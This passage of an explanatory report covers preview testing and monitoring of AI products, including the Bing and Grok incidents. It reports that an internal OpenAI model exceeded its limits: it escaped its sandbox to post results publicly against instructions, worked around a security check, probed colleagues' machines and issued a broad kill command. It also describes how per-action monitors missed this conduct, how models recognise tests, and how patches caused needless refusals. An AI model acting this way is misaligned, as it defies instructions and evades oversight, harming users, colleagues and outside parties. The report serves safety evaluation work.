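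Anthropic's later tests show how much an attack success rate depends on the attacks used. None of the attacks in its original test succeeded against three of its newer models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, 17.6 per cent of the new attacks that reached the model succeeded. Adding the best safeguards available that month lowered this only to 16.7 per cent. The safeguards that protected users when Anthropic first widened access would therefore have done little against these later attacks.

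The current safeguards do much better. With both the scanning and the classifier, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios. It now trains its models on a growing library of attacks, some of which it found by monitoring real use. The pilot's users can contribute attacks to such a library that a fixed test can't, but only if somebody notices them.

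### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Developers also run previews inside their own companies. In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and monitored its behaviour. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong when staff used the model.

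In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules and, after about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox that should have stopped it and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

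OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six later record submissions cited it. The leaked training trick probably hurt nobody outside OpenAI, but the company could not take it back, just as it could not have taken back a customer's medical records if the model had posted those. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems, and the developers took longer to notice, finding out only afterwards.

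In another case, a user asked the model to solve a problem for which other AI systems had already submitted private solutions. The model tried to obtain those solutions, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so anyone reading the record at that moment could have stopped it. The automated controls evaluated each action separately, and each could look acceptable on its own.

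After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access. Its existing tests had missed the behaviour, so it built new ones from the failures staff had seen. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. OpenAI says improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in use.

The main addition to supervision was a monitor that follows the whole run, looking for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI later adopted a similar arrangement for outside users of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done in long sessions. In this preview the users were OpenAI's own employees, who probably understood the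 record of a long programming session much better than most customers would.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It did not publish the number of cases or the share caught, so outsiders can't calculate the monitor's recall. The runs also differed from the originals, partly because a model can act differently each time. More basically, OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the results are some evidence that the fix worked but much weaker evidence that the monitor would detect a new kind of failure.

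Some of the missed actions also show how much depends on the severity rating. In one run, the model searched its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, commands were hanging, so the model issued an instruction that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The instruction timed out before it took effect. This was minor when rated by actual harm, but might have been serious when rated by possible harm if a colleague's work had been running there.

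OpenAI restored access to the model, still only inside the company and with staff monitoring it, and made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative. It has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection. In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many people used the model or for how long, and it would have relied partly on the new monitor to detect any circumvention.

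## Changing the product after a fault is found

OpenAI could pause its long-running model while it built better safeguards, because only its own staff were using the model. A developer with customers usually has to change the product while people are using it, and changes made within an hour are cruder than those that take a month.

### The available patches

Developers rarely publish how long their patches take, so the delays below are rough estimates for a team that has already found the fault and has the tools to change the product. A filter here means a classifier that blocks any message or reply it flags.

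| Patch | Typical delay | What it fixes | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account or feature | Minutes | Faults confined to that user or feature | Everything useful the feature did |
| Rolling back | Minutes to a day | Faults that a recent change introduced | Whatever that change had repaired |
| Capping session length | Hours to days | Faults that build up over a long conversation | Long tasks, because the model loses what the user told it |
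| Editing the system prompt | Hours to a day | Unwanted tone, topics or habits | Replies on unrelated subjects |
| Adjusting a filter | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Harmful content that software can recognise | Harmless content that resembles it |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Gaps and bad habits in what the model has learned | Potentially any behaviour, so testing starts again |

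In the bleach case, a rollback would not have helped, because no recent change had caused the fault. A cap of two turns would have ended that customer's session before her third question, but another customer might ask the same thing as their first question. The temporary block on questions about combining products worked immediately, but it also blocked people asking whether to dilute vinegar with water. Retraining the model on chemical hazards might be the best fix, but customers would have to wait weeks for it.

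The model receives the system prompt in every session, whatever the subject, so a sentence added to fix one fault can change answers to questions its author never considered. Such an edit is tempting because it is so short, but engineers can't predict these effects by rereading the sentence and have to run the product to see them.

The side effects of a filter are easier to estimate, because the model stays the same. In the earlier example of a million sessions, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one added about 9,000 false flags. Each one takes a reviewer three minutes if flags only send sessions for review, but if a flag blocks the reply, a customer with a harmless question gets no answer.

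A rollback is quick only if the developer has kept the whole earlier version, including its system prompt, settings and filters. Running the old model with the new system prompt creates a combination nobody has tested. Developers also apply fixes in sequence. When a GPT-4o update made the model too flattering, OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then rolled the update back.

### Bing Chat and its turn limits

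Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in early February 2023. After a week, *The new Bing & Edge* reported testers in more than 169 countries and a 71 per cent thumbs-up rate for the AI's answers. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or testers could provoke it into unhelpful replies that didn't fit the tone Microsoft intended.

Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, cites a Washington Post exchange in which Bing said it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The model's earlier replies are also part of its input, so hostility could build up over a session.

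Users and journalists probably noticed the fault first, and they certainly made it public. Microsoft was reading some conversations by hand at the time, so a reviewer may have seen a hostile session earlier, but in its posts Microsoft credits the testers and mentions no such discovery. In a later post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft said that its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that it ran the preview to find them.

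Reviewers could have searched the logs for long chats that went wrong. About 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 200 chats would have had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of these, but that one might have been friendly, since Microsoft counted only "a handful of cases" in which long sessions confused the model. Sorting the logs by length and reading the longest 200 would have been a much better search, and reviewers would not have needed to know in advance what goes wrong in long chats. The thumbs-up rate could not have revealed the problem, because it is an average over all answers, and most of those come from short chats.

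On Friday, 17 February, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day. In *The new Bing & Edge* post announcing the change, Microsoft explained that the software had to clear the context after each session so that the model wouldn't get confused. Engineers could set the cap without knowing exactly why the model misbehaved, and the five-turn limit was well below the 15 questions at which trouble began.

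That margin inconvenienced testers. Microsoft said the vast majority found their answers within five turns, but it also told Prakash that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10 per cent therefore had at least 15, which is seven or eight turns even if Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages, so the cap would have cut short at least one conversation in ten. Those testers had to start again and repeat whatever Bing needed to know. At first, ordinary searches also counted towards the daily limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media, and many testers asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats.

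Microsoft relaxed the limits in small steps.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft itself announced the first increase. The later dates come from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* confirms that the preview began without limits.

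By 25 March, testers could again hold conversations as long as those that had caused trouble, so Microsoft was relying on other fixes. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, one of these was a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. Microsoft also added a turn counter and let testers choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. It made Bing less restrained too, because some replies had been "unnecessarily constrained" or had sounded defensive. Outsiders cannot tell which of these changes did most to prevent hostile replies, because Microsoft's posts do not give counts of such replies from before and after.

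The cap on conversation length was a good first fix for a preview. It was crude, but testers could see exactly what it did, and Microsoft could relax it gradually. Its main drawback, apart from the annoyance, was that for several weeks the preview produced no evidence about long conversations, which Microsoft most needed to study.

### Grok's prompt changes

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. It was a full release on Musk's social network X, where it answers users' posts in public. Its record is useful here because several of its faults came from changes to the product.

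In February 2025, users inspecting Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. The company reverted it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should". The open prompt did let users find the change, but only after it had affected Grok's answers.

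A worse case followed on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. The change was made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions users who had asked about a baseball player's salary and HBO's name changes. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the fault.

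Someone got around xAI's existing review of prompt changes. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, say Grok posted one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. The 16 members of Congress who signed the letter asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May.

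xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update changed code that runs before a request reaches Grok, and by mistake brought back a set of old instructions. To find the harmful lines, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking what changes. It identified instructions not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. These instructions led Grok to match the tone of hateful posts.

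This explanation is probably incomplete. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that users had noticed the change "over the last couple days", which is longer than 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also told Grok over the preceding weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI said the cause was ["independent of the underlying language model"](), but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model.

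The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement, and Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk's post.

The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt edit could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. The ablations are decent evidence that the old instructions triggered the behaviour. They don't show that the model was sound, since a better-trained model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. Willison also found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so outsiders had no chance to spot it, though they had one in February.

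### Later failures, up to 2026

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025 without the safety report that other large developers usually publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Users soon found that when they asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's fault and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. On 15 July, xAI added lines to the system prompt telling the model to reason independently and to distrust outside sources about itself. xAI later added "even when asked" to one of these lines, which suggests that the original wording was incomplete.

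The next serious failure involved image editing, which Grok offered to all users in December 2025. By January, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* gives an estimate of millions of sexualised images, more than 20,000 of them depicting children, based on figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The company first restricted image generation to paying users. In mid-January it limited image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal.

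Those patches left large gaps. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subject had not consented. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, Virginia alleged that users could get around the restrictions through Grok's separate app and website, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. No court has yet ruled on the claims, but they suggest that engineers should test a patch through every route customers use to reach the product, which is easy to forget. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom was still investigating X in October, when it disclosed further restrictions on Grok, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports.

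A milder fault in August 2026 shows a different gap in monitoring. Grok gave users nonsensical replies while xAI said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Software that checks only whether a chatbot is answering can miss this kind of fault.

### What a monitoring team can do about a bad patch

A monitoring team sees a bad patch only after it has gone live. The team can then limit how long the damage lasts, depending on how quickly staff notice the fault and how quickly they are allowed to act.

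xAI's July 2025 update to Grok ran from 11 p.m. until about 3 p.m. the next day. The company says it observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating immediately. Staff took eight hours to notice the fault and another eight to switch Grok off if they first saw it at 7 a.m., or 12 hours and then four if they saw it at 11 a.m. Neither is a good result for a team that was supposed to be on duty all night, assuming xAI had set it up by then. Its statement thanked X users for helping to identify the problem. *Groks instructies*, a website that reproduces part of the statement, reports xAI as saying that technical staff monitor Grok and that user feedback helps significantly.

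Staff could probably have caught this fault much sooner by reading replies straight after the update. If a team reads 20 randomly chosen replies within ten minutes of every change, it has a 99 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one reply in five, but only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one reply in 100. Nobody has published the share of Grok's replies that were antisemitic that night.

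The team also needs a list of recent changes and permission to undo them without an executive's approval. With both, it can roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. The xAI team ran experiments to identify the lines that caused the fault. Such experiments help prevent a repeat, but they can wait until after a rollback, so that users don't keep getting hateful replies in the meantime. If nobody on duty knows that a colleague changed some code at 11 p.m., they may not think to roll it back.

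Reviewing changes beforehand would have done more than faster monitoring. In May, xAI promised to review edits to the prompt. In July, a change to other code introduced the harmful instructions, and a review limited to the prompt file might not have covered that change. A program that compares the full text sent to the model before and after each update would have shown the extra lines at once, wherever they came from. xAI says it tests the model together with its Grok software before release, but doesn't explain in its account why those tests missed this update.

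### Checking that a patch works

The household company rolled back the patch that made its chatbot refuse to discuss bleach, and has since found a narrower wording. With this wording, the chatbot should warn against mixing products that react dangerously and answer other cleaning questions as usual. Before using it, the engineers want better evidence than they had for the first patch.

They first reproduce the fault. Because the model's answers vary, they run the original version 25 times on each of the four saved sessions, and it gives dangerous advice in 31 of the 100 runs. At that rate, running each session once would produce four safe answers about 23 per cent of the time, even without a patch. A single clean run of the saved sessions is therefore weak evidence that a patch has worked.

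Next, they repeat the test with each patch and add two sets of questions. One has 100 new questions about other dangerous mixtures, because customers won't all ask about bleach and vinegar in the same words. The other has 500 harmless cleaning questions, 150 of which mention bleach. Reviewers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

| Test | Original | First patch | Narrower patch | Change from original to narrower patch, with 95% interval |
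|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice, saved sessions | 31 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Down 31 points (22 to 40) |
| Dangerous advice, new questions | 24 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Down 21 points (12 to 30) |
| Needless refusals, harmless questions | 10 of 500 | 140 of 500 | 25 of 500 | Up 3 points (1 to 5) |
| Wrong answers, harmless questions | 6 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 8 of 500 | Up 0.4 points (down 1 to up 2) |

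The first patch refuses 28 per cent of the harmless questions, a fault engineers would miss if they counted only dangerous advice, on which it does very well. The earlier shadow replay of one day's requests may have included too few questions about bleach to reveal this.

The narrower patch clearly reduces dangerous advice but doesn't eliminate it. With three failures in 100 new questions, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. The patch also causes a few more needless refusals, which is acceptable when the fault could expose a customer to toxic gas. The small rise in wrong answers may be chance, but a real increase of nearly two percentage points is also possible. The engineers should read the three failures. If all of them involve brand names that the chatbot doesn't recognise as bleach, they can add the names to its instructions. They then need new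 questions for the next test.

The company then releases the patch in steps, first lifting the temporary block for 200 of its 2,000 customers. Customers have averaged two sessions each so far, so this group might have 400 sessions over a similar period. That is enough to reveal common side effects, and a patch as overcautious as the first one would bring complaints within a day or so. But it barely tests the repair, because dangerous advice had appeared in only one session in 1,000. Even if the patch did nothing, there would be a 67 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous advice in 400 sessions.

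Suppose it goes well, and the company extends the patch to everyone. Reviewers search the next 4,000 sessions the same way and find no dangerous advice, compared with four cases in the first 4,000. That is encouraging, but if four cases were spread at random across 8,000 sessions, all four would fall in the first half one time in 16. The evidence from live use is therefore weaker than it looks, so the company should rely more on the controlled tests. It should also keep searching, since a change to the model or the product sheets could bring the fault back.

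One new case would not prove that the patch had failed. If the patch cut dangerous advice to an eighth of the old rate, as results on the new questions suggest, the company should expect an average of half a case per 4,000 sessions, which means about a 39 per cent chance of at least one case in that many sessions. Reviewers should still investigate any new case, because another customer's safety may depend on what they find.

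Finally, the engineers keep the four sessions and both sets of questions as a permanent test, and run it before every later change, including changes that seem unrelated to bleach. In case they have to delete the saved logs, they also write invented conversations that provoke the same fault. They first check that each one produces the dangerous answer in the original version, because otherwise a safe answer after the patch would not be evidence that the patch worked.

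## What a preview of a given size can and cannot reveal

The household company found the bleach fault because it occurred in about one session in 1,000 and customers had held 4,000 sessions. If the company had ended the preview after 500, there would have been a 61 per cent chance that the chatbot had not given the advice to anyone, in which case reviewers could not have found the fault even by reading every log.

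### The chance that a fault occurs at least once

Suppose a fault has a prevalence of p, and the sessions are independent, which means that a fault in one session doesn't make a fault in another more or less likely. Each session is then free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and n sessions are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is the remainder:

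chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for several sample sizes, if reviewers recognise the fault whenever they read it.

| Sessions read | Fault in 1 of 100 | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 100,000 | Highest plausible prevalence if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 3 in 1,000 |
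| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 3 in 100,000 |

The last column shows how common the fault could still be when reviewers have found nothing. It gives the prevalence, p, at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. If (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/n as the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

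Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats in the AMIE trial, so the same rule gives an upper limit of 3 per cent for the rate of stops. If each of the Boston clinic's roughly 40,000 patients used AMIE once, supervisors might have to stop anywhere from none to 1,200 chats. Brodeur and colleagues present the trial as evidence of initial feasibility and safety. It is good evidence that a clinic can run such a system, but on safety it rules out only dangers that would make supervisors stop more than about one chat in 33.

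### One fault in 100,000 sessions, from preview to launch

Suppose the household chatbot has another, much rarer fault. In one session in 100,000, it recommends drain cleaner for removing limescale from a kettle. The preview has now reached 10,000 sessions. The chance that the chatbot has given this advice to anyone is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 9.5 per cent. If staff read a random 1 per cent of the sessions, the chance that one of those 100 contains the advice is 0.1 per cent.

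Better detection would help only up to a point, because nine times out of ten the preview would contain no faulty session to find. A classifier that scored every session with 95 per cent recall for this fault would raise the chance of finding it from 0.1 to 9.1 per cent.

The company then opens the chatbot to everyone and gets 10 million sessions a day. The model is the same, but the fault now occurs about 100 times a day. If staff read 1 per cent of the first day's sessions, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one case. At three minutes per session, that takes 5,000 hours. By the end of the day, about 100 customers have received the advice.

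The company would have needed about 300,000 preview sessions, or 150,000 customers at two sessions each, for a 95 per cent chance that the fault would occur. If staff had still read only 1 per cent of sessions, the preview would have needed 30 million sessions for the same chance of finding the fault, as many as the product gets in its first three days after launch.

### Why real previews reveal less than this

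These calculations treat the preview's sessions as independent and as typical of the sessions that will follow the launch. Usually they are neither.

The 10,000 sessions might come from 500 customers who used the chatbot 20 times each. If a fault depends on the customer, repeat sessions with the same people reveal little more. Suppose one customer in 100,000 writes in a dialect in which the model confuses two product names, and gets dangerous advice every time. The fault still occurs in one session in 100,000, but the chance that the preview includes such a customer is 0.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if every session came from a different customer. If the fault does not appear, the company can say that it affects at most about three customers in 500, a much weaker assurance than three sessions in 10,000.

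*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for treating tasks as independent, that the software effectively resets between them. Long sessions, memory and tool use break that condition. If the household chatbot records a customer's marble worktops as granite, the mistake can spoil its advice for months.

Testers also differ from the public. Patients in the AMIE trial had to speak English as their main language, have an account on the clinic's website and have a single complaint that triage staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The 3 per cent limit applies to people like them. Recruiting more patients under the same rules would not extend it to a patient with poor English and three complaints. A fault that arises only among people the developer excluded cannot appear in the preview, however large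 it is.

Payment changes what testers do. Brodeur and colleagues offered patients $25 for the chat, and later $50 because recruitment was slow. A paid tester may keep answering questions that would make an ordinary user give up. Spring Health also paid its testers for their time, so the hours they spent are weak evidence of how much time people would choose to spend with the chatbot, and no evidence of whether some would spend too much.

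Attackers usually come later, once a product is popular enough to be worth the effort, and they can repeat a request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

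A program judged the replies, and it may have wrongly marked some as harmful. One false alarm in every 10,000 replies would make 63 per cent of the requests look unsafe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. So the results are decent evidence that a model that refuses a request once in a preview may still comply if a user keeps asking. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes in wording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording reveals little about the others.

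### Harm that no single log shows

A reviewer who reads the session can recognise the bleach advice as a fault in one reply. Other harms develop over many conversations, each of which may look acceptable. Suppose a lonely customer talks to the household chatbot every evening, first about stains and later about his day. The chatbot is polite and never gives bad advice, but after four months he has stopped calling his sister. A reviewer who opens any one of those logs will find a friendly chat and may well rate it highly.

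In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. A preview whose testers mostly have short conversations would produce many correct hotline replies and perhaps none of the later failures.

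OpenAI's example of a slowly reinforced delusion is a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond as if this were play and explore the idea with him, and the conversation could strengthen his belief even if no single reply contained a false statement.

More testers can't make up for a short preview. If a harm takes 60 days to develop, a 30-day preview won't reveal it, however many people take part. Developers also tend to change the product during a preview, so somebody who takes part for four months may have used five versions, and staff can't easily tell which versions contributed to any harm.

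Reading across conversations can reveal some of these patterns, but the developer has to connect the conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them when a later request would look harmless on its own. In the company's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some therefore probably contained errors, which could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent user.

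OpenAI reported that safe replies improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in those about harming others, but it didn't give the starting rates. If the improvement is relative, 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so they are evidence of how the model handles such situations, not of how often users get into them.

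### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates the shares of users who show signs of serious distress. The last two columns below apply those shares to 800 million weekly users and to a preview with 2,000 users. OpenAI's chief executive gave the 800 million figure in October 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

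| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People among 800 million | Expected in a preview of 2,000, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.4 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 3 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 3 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan, which the share of users excludes.

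If a general chatbot's testers resembled ChatGPT's users, a preview with 2,000 testers would probably include someone in serious distress every week. But there would be too few such people to measure how well the chatbot responded to them. If it responded badly to one in ten of those with suicidal plans, there would be only about a one in four chance of a bad response in a given week, and the company might not notice it.

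To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially as its methods and users changed. It also acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives, but gave no figures for precision or recall. If the company knew its error rates, it could correct a raw count of flagged users like this:

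true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the system flags 0.07 per cent of users for psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of users with neither condition and has a recall of 80 per cent, the true share is 0.025 per cent, or 200,000 people. If it never flags anyone wrongly but has a recall of 50 per cent, the true share is 0.14 per cent, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI may already have corrected its estimates for such errors, but outsiders can't check.

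OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent across these areas. It did not publish the rate of such replies in real use before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people still receive them. On OpenAI's own tests, the updated model's replies about suicide and self-harm met the standard 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that these tests were deliberately hard and that their error rates don't represent average use.

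Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Individual ratings are therefore quite uncertain, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain a large drop in undesirable replies.

City AM's *ChatGPT* raises the questions of whether people develop these symptoms because of AI or turn to it when they are already in crisis, and how often ChatGPT's interventions prevent harm. A developer can't answer either question from a weekly count, since even a chatbot that made nobody ill would have many ill users. The developer would have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who don't have access.

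### Following people for longer and choosing what to test

A preview suits that comparison because the developer controls who gets in. The developer can give half the applicants access immediately, make the other half wait, and ask both groups about sleep, friendships and mood each month. But if 0.15 per cent of people without access would develop a serious problem during the study, and the chatbot doubles that rate, the developer would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

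The comparison also works only if the harm appears before the study ends and the people who drop out resemble those who stay. The second is doubtful, because someone in crisis may stop answering questionnaires. A smaller study could still measure more common changes, such as people sleeping less or seeing friends less often.

A developer can find faults in single replies with less testing by concentrating on requests that are likely to go wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of the household chatbot's sessions involve descaling a kettle, and the drain-cleaner fault occurs only in these, affecting one in 2,000 of them. If engineers ask 6,000 varied questions about descaling kettles, they have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. They would need 300,000 ordinary sessions to have the same chance. If they get three dangerous answers, they can multiply 3/6,000 by 2 per cent to estimate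 the fault's overall prevalence at one in 100,000 sessions.

This method, called enriched or stratified sampling, depends on knowing which sessions are likely to contain the problem. If the chatbot also recommends drain cleaner for coffee machines, and does so equally often across all sessions, the engineers' estimate will be half the true figure, and they won't be able to tell from their results. They also need to review some random sessions to catch problems outside the group they chose.

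*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives evidence that failures cluster. In variations on school maths problems, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the wrong answers. Maths is a favourable case because a program can check each answer and the test designers know every way in which the problems vary, neither of which is true of household advice.

Angell and colleagues focus on the model's replies rather than the requests. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, and collect replies from this version. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as one hundredth. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one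 in 10,000. The same number of replies from the original model would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including even one harmful reply that rare.

The unsafe version has to be able to produce every harmful reply the original could give, and engineers need access to the model's inner workings. A household company that rents its model from another developer won't have that access. The method estimates the risk for a given question, so the company still has to find out what its customers ask.

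### Simulated users and replayed conversations

Having a model play the user, as Microsoft did when testing Bing, makes it easy to test long conversations. The household company could run a thousand 200-turn chats overnight in which a simulated customer becomes steadily more anxious about germs, and check whether the advice grows more extreme. But it would learn only how the chatbot responds to the customer its engineers imagined. A simulated customer can't become dependent on the chatbot, and may escalate faster or more steadily than a real person.

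Simulation can also leave gaps that carry over into later studies. Brodeur and colleagues had refined AMIE with simulated patients and tested it with actors, but neither step covered psychiatric complaints. Because of this, they excluded patients with those complaints from the trial with real patients, and the trial produced no evidence about them either.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified records as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Those conventional tests included exam questions and programming tasks, which are easier to recognise than a simulated customer, but the risk applies to any artificial conversation.

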